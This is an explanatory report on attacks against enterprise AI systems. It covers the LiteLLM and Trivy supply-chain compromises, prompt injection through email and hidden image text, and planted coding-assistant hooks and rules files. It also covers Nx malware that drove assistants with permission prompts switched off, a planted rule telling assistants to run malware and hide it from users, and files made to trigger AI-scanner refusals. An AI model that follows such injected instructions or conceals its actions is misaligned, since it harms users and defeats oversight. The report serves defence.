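# Attacks on enterprise AI deployments through development pipelines, SaaS platforms and operational workflows

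## What is an enterprise AI deployment, and what in it can be attacked?

An enterprise AI deployment is everything a company puts in place to use AI models in its own business: the models, the programs that pass work to them, the company data they draw on, and the keys and passwords that join one part to the next. A help desk where software drafts the replies is one example. An assistant that writes code for a bank's engineers is another, and so is the chatbot inside the accounting package that a small firm rents by the month. (The trade calls software rented over the internet "software as a service", or SaaS.)

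Companies differ in how much of this they run themselves. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a March report from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, sorts them into consumers, which use another firm's model unmodified; integrators, which connect a model to their own data and tools; and trainers, which train models or develop autonomous agents. Mandiant classes most companies as consumers or integrators. A company's category determines what attackers can target. Mandiant describes one company whose leaders feared theft of their model and poisoning of its training data, and had their security team work on both. The application sent its requests to an outside provider, so the company had no model to steal or training data to poison.

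Companies have also moved from AI that mostly looked things up for staff in 2025 to agents that call other programs and change the settings of live services in 2026, according to the second edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026). Staff who read a wrong answer have a chance to catch it before acting on it, but an agent may carry out a wrong instruction and do damage before anyone notices.

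### The parts and the secrets that join them

An enterprise AI deployment is built around a model, a trained program that takes in text and produces text. Many companies don't have their own copy of a model and instead send requests over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each request includes an API key, a long string of characters that works as a password for programs and identifies the account to bill. An API key is one kind of secret, the security term for any credential a program uses to prove its identity, including passwords and access tokens.

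A company with several applications and several AI providers often puts an AI gateway between them. The gateway sends each request to the right provider and holds the keys for all the providers. LiteLLM is a common one. In August 2026, Microsoft listed what a LiteLLM gateway may have access to: the providers' keys, a master key for the gateway, the login for its database, and records of the "virtual keys" it issues to the company's applications so that they never handle the providers' keys.

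The retrieval store holds company documents, such as manuals, policies and old support tickets, in a form that software can search. Before the model answers a question, a program fetches the relevant passages and adds them to the request. Mandiant found that once internal data became easy to search, users came across sensitive files they should never have been able to open. The faulty permissions already existed but had gone unnoticed.

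An orchestration platform, such as Langflow, Flowise or Kestra, is software for building and running AI workflows that connect models to databases and tools. These platforms run tasks by design, so anyone who gains the ability to create a workflow can often run code on the server without a further exploit, as Microsoft notes of Kestra.

An agent is an AI system that produces text and also uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending email. A coding assistant is an agent that reads and writes code, either on a developer's machine or in a build pipeline. A build pipeline, also called CI/CD, is the set of automated steps that test, package and release software. When an engineer changes a line in a banking app, for example, the pipeline runs the tests and releases the new version if they pass.

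Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. An MCP server is a connector written to that standard. It runs on the user's device or on the internet, and it gives the model actions to perform, data to read and ready-made prompts for particular tasks. The connector has the same permissions as the user, so if a support clerk can open any customer's file, the clerk's connector can too. Each action must carry a label stating whether it can change data. The server's publisher writes the label, so its accuracy depends on the publisher's honesty.

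Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a newer kind of add-on called skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads when a task needs them. A skill for refunds might contain two pages of company rules and a small program the agent can run to calculate the amount. Anyone who can write to the folder can change what the agent does. Because the agent can run code from it, Red Hat's *Agent skills* (2026) advises companies to restrict who may change it.

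Much of the SaaS world depends on OAuth tokens, which are secrets that let one online service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. When an employee clicks "allow" to let a scheduling program read her calendar, the program uses an OAuth token to do so, and a thief who copies the token can read the calendar too. In an intrusion Mandiant investigated at a SaaS provider, the attacker used a developer's session to collect OAuth tokens for GitHub, a code-hosting service, and spread a self-copying program across about 100 internal code repositories.

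### One request, from email to database

Larkmoor is an invented furniture retailer with an AI support assistant. A customer, Dana, writes that her table arrived with a cracked leg, and gives the order number. Her email goes to the help-desk software that Larkmoor rents. An orchestration platform retrieves the email, fetches the policy on damaged goods from the retrieval store, and sends the email, the policy and the standing instructions together to the gateway, which forwards them to the provider's model. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and an MCP server passes that request to the customer database and returns Dana's record. The model drafts a reply from the record, and the assistant emails it to Dana, with no employee involved at any step.

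Each step needs a credential, and at each step a component accepts something without checking it.

| Step | Credential in use | Accepted on trust | Who could tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads the email | OAuth token for the support mailbox | The message, as a customer's question | Anyone who can send an email; anyone who holds the token |
| Orchestration platform runs the workflow | Platform login, plus the secrets stored in the workflow | The workflow as last saved | Anyone who gets past the login; publishers of the code underneath |
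| Retrieval store supplies the policy | Password for the store | Every document in the store, as genuine | Any employee or program with permission to add documents |
| Gateway forwards the request | Larkmoor's virtual key, exchanged for the provider's API key | Any caller with a valid virtual key | Anyone who can break in through the gateway's management pages; publishers of its packages |
| Model asks for the order | Provider's API key | All the text in the request | The writer of any part of that text |
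| MCP server takes the look-up | Access token for that server | The agent's request, as Larkmoor's wish | Publisher of the server; anyone who can steer the model |
| Database returns the record | Database account and password | Any query under that account | Anyone who holds the password or can alter the query |
| Assistant sends the reply | OAuth token with permission to send | The draft, as fit to send | Anyone who influenced an earlier step |

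The mailbox is the only part of Larkmoor's system that is deliberately open to strangers, and the model reads what they send. The model receives Dana's email, the policy and the company's instructions as one text, so a sentence in an email can work as an instruction. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system does what the attacker wants. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, email or web page. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) from CrowdStrike, a security company, describes attackers who hid text in a phishing email to confuse the AI system that sorted incoming mail, hoping the message would get through. CrowdStrike adds that such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale. In an email to Larkmoor, the hidden text might ask for another customer's address.

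Many of the weaknesses further along the chain are older than AI. Companies hire Mandiant to test their systems by attacking them, and in several of these tests Mandiant found chatbots and similar interfaces vulnerable to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets a visitor insert commands into a database query. In one case, the testers used an order-number look-up much like Larkmoor's to extract records from the order management system. In another test, they exploited a flaw in an agent's tool to recover the key that the agent used to read service tickets in a SaaS product. They also asked an agent to list its internal tools and interfaces, which requires no flaw and can show an attacker where to go next. Because these were commissioned tests, they show that such weaknesses exist in working products, but not how often criminals exploit them.

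The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) requires a server to verify that any access token it receives was meant for that server, and forbids it from passing the token through to another service. A token for the calendar should therefore not open the order database. But this check does not stop an attacker who steals the order token and uses it for orders, because those requests carry a valid token.

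What an attacker gains depends on which step they compromise. With Larkmoor's virtual key, they can use models at Larkmoor's expense, up to any spending limit the company has set. If they control the gateway, they can get the key for every provider Larkmoor uses, along with the database behind the gateway. Microsoft likewise says that retrieval and orchestration software concentrates credentials, access to data and permission to run code in the same few programs.

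Larkmoor's engineers wrote very little of this software. The gateway, the orchestration platform and the MCP server came from outside the company, and each pulls in more code from package registries, the public stores from which developers install shared software. A supply chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software or a service they already trust. In March 2026, for example, a criminal group that calls itself TeamPCP, and that Google calls UNC6780, planted malicious code in LiteLLM. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the group used this and related compromises to take cloud keys and GitHub tokens directly from victims' build environments. Dana's request would not show an attack like this, because a build pipeline runs before the first customer writes in. The pipeline also holds its own credentials.

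### AI as tool, as target and as bait

Reports on AI and cybercrime often mix three different matters. One is attackers' own use of AI. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers had used AI for all 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods from reconnaissance to final damage. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample shows the range of uses better than how common each use is. The November issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

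AI systems are also targets. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers broke in through a flaw in Langflow, which gave them credentials and a place to install malware, including ransomware. It also cites postmark-mcp, an imitation of the MCP server that lets agents send email and read statistics through the email service Postmark. The imitation forwarded users' emails to the attacker.

Criminals also use AI's popularity as bait. They have passed off malware as AI models, including DeepSeek, and placed adverts that exploited shared ChatGPT links to trick people looking for Mac help into running harmful commands. A fake ChatGPT download belongs in this group because it relies on the victim wanting an AI product, even though the attack need not involve an AI system.

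Confusing attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems leads to misread numbers. In the foreword to its report, CrowdStrike says attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. It then warns that for companies that build AI into their development pipelines, SaaS platforms and operational workflows, "AI systems themselves become part of the ...", meaning the places where an attacker can try to get in. The 89% figure is not evidence for this warning, because it measures the rise in attacks by people who use AI, not how often anyone attacks an AI system.

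Some incidents involve both attackers' use of AI and attacks on AI. In August 2025 an attacker uploaded malicious packages for Nx, a tool for building software, to the JavaScript registry npm. Their code used AI assistants that victims had already installed to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike, which responded at more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code, classifies the case as attackers' use of AI, but it was equally an abuse of the victims' own AI tools. This report covers attacks that target AI, including cases like Nx. It discusses attackers' other uses of AI, and fake AI products, only where they bear on such attacks.

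### The software around the model

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading developers, "remain highly resilient to direct compromise". It had seen no breakthrough against their core security logic. Attackers were instead targeting the open-source libraries that link the models to other programs, the connectors to outside data, and the files that configure skills. They used methods familiar from earlier supply chain attacks.

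Google sells frontier models, so it has an interest in this finding. The finding is also narrower than it may sound, because an attacker can use prompt injection without breaking into the model. The model runs as its developer built it but follows the attacker's text. Mandiant's testers did this with text embedded in an image that appeared on screen as a single pixel, so a person could not see the text but the system could read it.

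An attacker can copy a model without breaking into it. As of February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had observed no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, which are well-resourced and often state-backed. But it had dealt with frequent attempts by private-sector organisations to carry out model extraction, which means querying a model repeatedly and using its answers to build an imitation.

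If a company holds its own model, attackers can steal it like any other file. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a news story on Google's September follow-up, describes extortion cases at technology, media and healthcare firms in which attackers stole the companies' own models, prompts and source code. One healthcare company, which unlike Mandiant's client had good reason to fear model theft, lost a model and drug research to a group that threatened to publish both.

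Companies that rent their models are exposed mostly through the gateways, connectors and packages. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, described a newer category of attacker that targets AI systems as companies build them into their operations, and gave UNC6780 as an example.

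## How do attackers get in through the software packages that AI projects use?

When a developer installs a package from a registry such as Python's PyPI, the installer also fetches any other packages the first one needs. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore run code on the machines of people who have never heard of it.

### How one poisoned package reaches many companies

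A project lists the packages it depends on. For each package, the developer can "pin" one exact version or accept any version within a range. If the version is not pinned, the installer picks the newest release within the range. Developers leave the range open to get bug fixes automatically, but this also lets in malicious releases.

LiteLLM, the AI gateway that UNC6780 attacked in March 2026, shows how common open version ranges are. It can run as a server or as a library inside other programs. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, 2,337 packages on PyPI depend on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed the poisoned versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts unpinned installs at 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs.

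Suppose a developer at Larkmoor installs a tool for building agents. The tool uses LiteLLM, so the installer downloads that too, although she didn't choose it and may not know about the dependency. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the project's notice to its users, warned that agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools might have brought in the poisoned versions this way.

Many installs run unattended in build pipelines, which typically start a fresh machine for each job and reinstall every package on the project's list. A busy pipeline can therefore receive a poisoned release many times a day, while a developer's laptop may receive it once. The pipeline's machine also needs secrets, such as a cloud key for releasing the finished program. If the team publishes its own packages, the machine may also hold the credential for publishing the next release. An attacker who copies that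 credential can poison the team's package and reach its users too.

Attacking open-source packages takes much less effort than breaking into a software maker and altering its product, as Russian spies did to SolarWinds in 2020. In *Batten Down Your Packages*, a guide from Google and Mandiant, Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) find that package attacks need less planning but are also easier to notice, so defenders usually discover them sooner. They cite Open Source Security Foundation figures showing that the number of malicious open-source packages identified rose 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. Better detection may explain part of the rise, since the figures count only packages that were caught. Vanderlee and Carrera expect AI coding tools to add to the problem. In one case they describe, North Korean attackers reportedly uploaded malicious cryptocurrency-themed packages, and an AI coding agent helped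 add one of them to a legitimate trading project.

### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

UNC6780's best-known campaign began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Companies run Trivy inside their build pipelines, which also hold secrets such as passwords and access keys.

GitHub lets a project run automated jobs that can access the project's secrets when an outsider proposes a change to the code. In late February 2026, according to Trend Micro, someone using the handle MegaGame10418 exploited a mistake in Trivy's set-up of this feature and stole an access token belonging to Aqua's automation account. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing its credentials. Aqua later said that it had not replaced them all at once, and that the attackers may have seen some of the new tokens.

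On March 19, UNC6780 used credentials that still worked to alter 76 of the 77 release tags in the repository that many pipelines use to run Trivy, and all seven tags in a related repository. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to a particular state of the code, and the attackers pointed these tags to malicious code. A pipeline that used one of the altered tags to fetch an existing release received the attackers' code at its next run, even though its owner had changed nothing.

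The code was a credential stealer that Google Threat Intelligence Group calls SANDCLOCK. It searched the memory of the program that runs each build job, where secrets are readable while the job uses them. It also collected cloud credentials and SSH keys for logging in to servers, and encrypted what it found. Every project that ran the altered scanner risked exposing the credentials for its own releases.

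Within days the attackers moved on to other software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to CanisterWorm, a self-copying program on npm, and then to Checkmarx, another security company. On March 23 the attackers pushed malicious updates to KICS, a Checkmarx scanner. Akamai believes they used credentials from the earlier thefts. They also tampered with Checkmarx extensions on OpenVSX, a public store of add-ons for code editors.

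The attackers targeted LiteLLM, whose developers ran Trivy to check their own releases, on March 24. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* found three classes of static release credentials, which stay valid until somebody cancels them, exposed in the shared environment where LiteLLM built its software. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded two versions of their own, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI. They did not need to change LiteLLM's source code, and LiteLLM says they never did.

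Three days later, the attackers published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for adding phone calls and text messages to programs. PyPI traces both the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases to an access token exposed through Trivy. The attackers may therefore have compromised Telnyx through the original theft at Trivy, not through LiteLLM.

In late March the group claimed responsibility for several of these attacks. It had compromised an AI gateway and a telephone library less than ten days after altering a security scanner. In both cases, users installed what looked like an ordinary update.

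### What the poisoned LiteLLM releases took, and how people found them

Both LiteLLM versions carried malicious code in a gateway server file. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if nobody had used LiteLLM since installing it. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys, and tokens for Kubernetes, software for running programs across groups of machines. It also took environment variables, the settings where many companies keep their API keys for AI providers. It sent the stolen data to an internet address chosen to resemble LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch found that the malware also tried to spread to other machines through Kubernetes.

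A developer found the malware because it overloaded a computer. InfoQ (2026) quotes the developer, McMahon, whose Mac had begun "stuttering hard" with its processor at full load. After a software restart failed, McMahon photographed the screen as evidence and forced the machine off. FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI, which received 13 user reports in all. A stealer that used less processing power might have stayed available longer.

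The attackers, or people helping them, then tried to hide the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes hundreds of automated accounts flooding the public discussion on GitHub. The project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned", and FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts.

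Published accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's notice gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, repeats that figure. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, the step that stops further downloads. InfoQ also gives roughly 40 minutes but appears to count from McMahon's report. Different starting points may therefore explain part of the discrepancy, but not all of it, because LiteLLM also counts from the upload. PyPI's figure is the better one because PyPI runs the registry and has records of both the upload and the quarantine. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, a window that covers PyPI's longer period.

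The download counts differ for much the same reason. FutureSearch reports 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, or about 1,000 a minute. PyPI reports over 119,000 over a longer period, or nearly 800 a minute. The rates are broadly similar, but PyPI's count covers the whole time.

Neither count gives the number of victims. One company's pipeline may download the same package repeatedly, and security firms download packages to inspect them. A company can also install a package once and copy the result to hundreds of servers. The poisoned versions did not reach some of LiteLLM's heaviest users, including companies that ran the official ready-made image of the gateway server, which pins its dependencies, and customers of LiteLLM's hosted service. Google warned that the attack could expose a considerable number of keys for AI providers, but this was a prediction, not a count of exposed keys.

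Mandiant estimates that the campaign as a whole affected more than 1,000 SaaS environments, according to the Internet Storm Center, a monitoring service of the SANS Institute. This estimate counts affected environments, which makes it more useful than any download total, but it doesn't measure how many companies lost secrets through LiteLLM in particular. In its updates on the campaign, the Internet Storm Center also reported a breach of the European Commission's cloud systems and the theft of Cisco source code through a breach linked to Trivy.

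Larger reported figures need more caution. CloudSEK's data include a figure of 8,844, but the company says this does not mean that 8,844 credentials were stolen, or even that there were 8,844 distinct credentials. Larsen (2026), an analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, wrote that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets "could potentially be circulating" after that spring's supply chain attacks. He was describing a possibility, and his statement covers more than one campaign.

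### The first hours after the theft

*Tracking TeamPCP*, an investigation by the cloud-security company Wiz, dates the attackers' first use of the stolen Trivy secrets to March 19, the day of the theft and hours after the malware went out. The attackers ran the stolen keys through TruffleHog, an open-source program that companies use to find their own leaked secrets. TruffleHog checks whether a key still works by sending a request to the cloud provider.

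The attackers used working keys to explore the victims' accounts and copy data. SecurityWeek, summarising Wiz's findings, reports that the attackers stole source code, configuration files and further secrets from GitHub repositories. In Amazon cloud accounts, they ran commands inside the victims' running programs and took data in bulk from file stores, databases and the service that holds passwords. The stolen data included more credentials, which could give access to other systems.

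Wiz thinks the speed suggests that UNC6780 used the stolen secrets itself, but could not rule out that the group had shared them. Akamai reports that Vect, a ransomware group, announced a partnership with UNC6780 soon after the LiteLLM attack. A company that replaced its keys as soon as it learned of the theft the next morning might already have been too late.

### Tampered releases that pass the trust checks

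A careful user could have noticed that the two compromised LiteLLM releases did not match the project's public source code. During its clean-up, LiteLLM made the same comparison for every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found no tampering.

When a pipeline builds a package, it can automatically attach an attestation, a signed statement of which project and build job produced it. An industry standard called SLSA grades the build process behind these statements, and its highest grade is Build Level 3. A company can set its systems to reject packages without a valid attestation, which would block a package that an attacker uploaded from his own computer using a stolen password.

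According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, UNC6780's later malware, DUSTMAKER, extracts tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines. The group uses these tokens to publish tampered packages that pass automated trust checks. DUSTMAKER appears in Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 2026 report.

The theft exploits how build machines prove their identity. A machine has no permanent signing key. Instead, GitHub gives it a short-lived OpenID Connect (OIDC) token, which proves that a particular job is running for a particular project. The machine sends the token to a certificate authority, receives a certificate, and signs the package with it. DUSTMAKER runs on the same machine during the same job, so it can copy the token while it is still valid and request a certificate in the project's name. According to Techzine,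 the resulting packages carry valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations.

Vectra AI's *Shai-Hulud Part 2* describes the same method in an attack on TanStack, a set of libraries for building websites. Malware took the token from memory and used it to get a genuine certificate from Sigstore, a widely used signing service. Sigstore issued the certificate to TanStack's own identity on GitHub. The attestation on the poisoned package showed that it came from TanStack's build process, but gave no assurance that the code was safe, because an attestation records only where a package came from.

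*The Spice Must Not Flow* (Larsen, 2026) describes the May 2026 campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud, in which UNC6780 poisoned GitHub's build caches to get its code onto the build machine. A cache stores files from one build so that the next can finish faster. If a job that handles code changes proposed by outsiders can write to the same cache that a release job reads from, an outsider can leave malicious files there for the release job to load.

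Vanderlee and Carrera recommend replacing long-lasting tokens with short-lived ones, which would have made LiteLLM's exposed release credentials much less useful to an attacker outside the release job. Short-lived tokens give little protection against malware already running inside the job, because it needs the token for only a few minutes.

Some of the group's malware also tried to avoid inspection by AI. Security companies increasingly use language models to read new packages and flag suspicious code. SiliconANGLE describes malicious files containing text framed as extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the attackers hoped an AI scanner would refuse to process the file and so never examine the code underneath. The finding does not include a success rate, and a scanner that treated a refusal as a warning sign would flag these files. DUSTMAKER also plants files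 in the folders of AI coding assistants.

### Worms, and attacks on hundreds of packages at once

In November 2025, months before the Trivy attack, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud infected 690 packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for npm tokens and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. People who installed those packages could then spread the worm in the same way. It therefore needed no list of targets, and it spread furthest through developers who maintained many popular packages.

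Larsen attributes Mini Shai-Hulud to UNC6780, but the similar name does not show that the group was behind the 2025 worm. Google dates the group's campaign of package attacks from February 2026. The group has since released its malware as open source, and Google expects other criminals to copy its methods, so similar code is now weaker evidence of who carried out an attack.

This makes it hard to identify ALTERED SPIDER, which compromised more than 300 dependencies in a single day. The name follows CrowdStrike's convention of ending criminal groups' names with "SPIDER". It may be CrowdStrike's label for UNC6780, since both are criminal groups that poison packages in large numbers. But the match is unconfirmed because it is based on similar methods, and anyone can now run UNC6780's code. Treating them as two separate groups could therefore count the same attackers or victims twice.

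Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data-security company, linked UNC6780 to 45 of the 132 supply chain incidents in its collection that had an identified attacker. The next most active groups each accounted for under 4%. UNC6780's share may be inflated because groups that announce their attacks, as it did in March, are easier to identify.

States also attack software packages. A North Korean group that CrowdStrike calls STARDUST CHOLLIMA poisoned 131 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. In March 2026, another attack hit axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to send web requests. The attackers deceived a maintainer to take over an account, then added a dependency that installed a backdoor, which gives an attacker continuing access. Google attributes this attack to a North Korean group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Google and CrowdStrike name groups separately,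 so this could be the same group as STARDUST CHOLLIMA.

The axios package, which isn't specific to AI, has over 100 million downloads a week. npm removed the malicious versions within three hours, but Google still helped affected customers in at least 13 countries and 15 industries.

### Were AI projects chosen for being AI?

The attack on LiteLLM in the March campaign can be explained without assuming that the attackers had a special interest in AI. The other main victims were a telephone library and two makers of security tools. The group stole whatever credentials the altered Trivy scanner could reach, and LiteLLM ran Trivy. CloudSEK argues that credentials for publishing software gave the attackers the clearest way to continue the campaign, because they could issue new releases under names that users already trusted. LiteLLM had such credentials, and many people installed its package.

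Later attacks had a similar mix of AI and other targets. Larsen lists projects hit on a single day, including Xinference, which runs AI models, the password manager Bitwarden and, again, Checkmarx. Datadog Security Labs examined the worm code that UNC6780 released and found that it searches for the settings files of AI coding tools, data from Slack, Discord and Signal, package registry tokens, and VPN and cloud settings.

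Other attackers are even less selective about their targets. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a Wiz study, describes a campaign that began in September 2026 and uses stolen GitHub tokens. Its software adds a secret-stealing job to every repository a token can open, whatever the repository contains, so an AI project can be hit without being targeted. Wiz found more than 13,500 of these additions across more than 850 accounts. A new GitHub control blocked the theft in public repositories, but the attackers succeeded in some private ones.

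Rubrik's data suggest the same. About 18% of the incidents it analysed involved AI, with a monthly peak of 28% in February 2026. However, these percentages cannot rule out that attackers prefer AI packages, because they do not compare AI packages with others that are equally popular and hold as many secrets.

The evidence for deliberate targeting of AI is stronger after March. Google found UNC6780 publishing altered copies of MCP servers, which only people connecting AI agents to other systems would have reason to install. The group also collects and sells credentials for AI tools. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) describes thieves who once took secrets from build pipelines and now also search source code and its history for cloud and AI credentials. The poisoning of Mastra, an AI framework, may also have been aimed at AI, but the choice of package alone is not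 enough to establish the attackers' motive.

Attackers probably targeted LiteLLM because it was popular and they could get its release credentials. The altered MCP servers are harder to explain that way, and suggest that by the summer of 2026 UNC6780 was seeking out companies that use AI agents.

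## How are AI coding assistants and their add-ons turned against their users?

A coding assistant runs under the developer's account, so it can open any file and run any program that she can, and use any key or password she has left accessible. An intruder who controls the assistant gets the same access without having to defeat the computer's own protections.

Assistants also act on what they read, whereas older code editors wait for a person to click "run". *Beyond source code*, a Google study of the files that coding agents trust, points out that an agent may find an instruction in a project's files and carry it out as a step in its task, although no developer has read it (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026).

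The intruder's activity is also hard to spot. AI coding assistants routinely read settings, run commands and contact outside servers. Malware that steals credentials does much the same, so a security team that sees these actions in its logs cannot easily tell which program performed them.

Attackers also steal AI assistants' configuration files. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that criminals who used to take passwords from browsers now also look for these files, some of which contain API keys in readable form. According to VentureBeat, a worm that spread in May 2026 collected the files that assistants use to connect to their MCP servers. Those files can hold keys for several outside services.

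### Malware that asks the victim's assistant for help

The Nx attack of August 2025 showed that malware could use an assistant without tampering with it. The altered Nx packages included a script that ran during installation and looked for three command-line assistants: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If the script found one, it started the assistant with permission prompts switched off and asked it in ordinary English to search the computer for files likely to contain cryptocurrency wallets, keys or other secrets, and to record their locations.

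Giving the assistant instructions in plain English has two advantages for the attacker. Security scanners look for code that searches a disk for wallets, and here the attacker didn't have to write any because the assistant did the searching. The attacker also didn't need to predict how each victim had arranged their files.

Some of the assistants produced the list and others declined, so the attackers could not rely on them. But a refusal gave victims little protection, because the script also collected GitHub and npm tokens with ordinary code. It then published the stolen data in new public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts, where other criminals could find it.

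### Settings files that start malware

Later attackers found that changing the assistant's settings was more dependable. Most assistants read small configuration files, some in the developer's home folder and some inside each project. Everyone who downloads a project also gets the configuration files inside it.

Some files that a coding assistant loads can contain a hook, a command that the assistant's software runs automatically whenever a session starts. Developers use hooks for chores such as checking that they have the right version of a tool. Other files, called rules files, contain written guidance that the model reads before it begins work, such as how the team wants its code formatted.

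If an attacker plants a hook, the software runs the hook's command without any input from the model, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does not stop the command. A planted rule, by contrast, is a prompt injection and works only if the model follows it.

Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) explains why reviewers miss these files. A malicious hook differs from a legitimate one only in the program it starts. Many teams also treat the files as personal preferences and check them less carefully than their product code.

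An attack on a Microsoft project in June 2026 used both kinds of file. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, traces it to May 19, when attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload three malicious versions of a Microsoft package called durabletask to PyPI. On June 5, a change appeared in the project's source code on GitHub under the same contributor's name. It was described as an edit to the program, but it only added five files: a credential stealer and four settings files that pointed to it. The change was backdated to March 2020 and included a note telling the build pipeline to skip its automatic checks.

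| Tool | What the planted file did | Did a model have to follow an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ran the stealer when a session started | No |
| Gemini CLI | Ran the stealer when a session started | No |
| Cursor | Described the stealer as a necessary part of project set-up | Yes |
| VS Code | Ran the stealer when the developer opened the folder | No |

The project was safe to download but not to open in one of these tools. Some editors first ask whether the developer trusts the folder, but someone who has worked on a Microsoft project for years has good reason to answer yes.

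The same contributor's name appeared in both attacks. Kurmi offers three possible reasons: Microsoft had not replaced all the stolen credentials after May, the worm had infected the contributor again, or the attackers had used another person's token and forged the name. The May malware contacted an internet address that UNC6780 was already known to use. This ties the group to the May attack more firmly than to the June one, where the shared contributor name is the main link.

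Hours after the change, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. But Kurmi describes one malicious change in one repository, and ComplexDiscovery notes that the public record does not establish whether the disabled repositories carried the code aimed at assistants. The shutdown also cut off access to the repository holding the official tool for releasing programs to Microsoft's Azure Functions service, and more than 20 developers soon reported that their build pipelines had stopped working.

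The Mini Shai-Hulud worm alters AI coding assistants' settings across a developer's whole machine. According to Tenable, it searches the home folder for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and several other assistants. It adds a hook that restarts the malware with each new session, and it keeps the developer's existing hooks so that everything continues to work as before. The malware then spreads to every GitHub repository that the developer's token can change. If an assistant accepts written rules, the worm also adds a rule to run the malware and not mention it to the user. The altered settings remain after the developer deletes the infected package.

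DUSTMAKER, UNC6780's later malware, works in a similar way. It leaves files in the hidden project folders that Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code load automatically, and Techzine reports that these files direct the assistant to run the attackers' scripts without the developer noticing. Mitchell adds that the malware sets up commands that run at start-up or during a build. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new files blend in with the clutter of hidden folders already in software projects.

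A state-backed group appears to have used altered settings to spread inside companies it had already entered. In November 2026 Google attributed several intrusions at cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe to MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, the suspected North Korean group that it also blames for the axios attack. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*, the group first deceived its way in with the help of AI, then changed the Claude Code settings in the firms' internal code repositories so that the assistant downloaded a backdoor. Advice to avoid unfamiliar projects would not have helped an employee who opened one of these repositories, because the code was the firm's own.

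Attackers also send such files to people outside any company. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra examined a settings file from a folder labelled as a coding challenge, a type of test employers give job applicants. Opening the folder made the applicant's computer download and run more code. The file closely resembled those from campaigns that trick IT workers with technical tests and that researchers often attribute to North Korea. Somebody submitted it to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, on March 19, 2026, and for several days no security product there flagged it.

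A settings file can do harm without running any program. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two that sent Claude Code's traffic to little-known outside services instead of Anthropic. Whoever runs such a service can read the developer's requests and source code, and could send back altered answers that add flaws to the developer's program. One file also turned off error reports and cost warnings. The evidence does not show that either service stole anything. The operator of one service sells through online marketplaces for cryptocurrency, so some users may have knowingly installed the file to get cheaper access.

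All of these cases involve files found in circulation. By contrast, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a repository that looked clean could expose a Claude Code user to prompt injection and to a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider controls the machine. Checking a project for suspicious files may therefore not be enough, but the demonstration is not evidence that criminals have used the method.

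### Add-ons that do more than they claim

Developers install add-ons deliberately, so an attacker who publishes one does not need to break into anything. An early example is postmark-mcp, an imitation Postmark connector. Its first 15 versions worked as described, but in September 2025 its publisher released another with one added line that blind-copied every email to an outside address.

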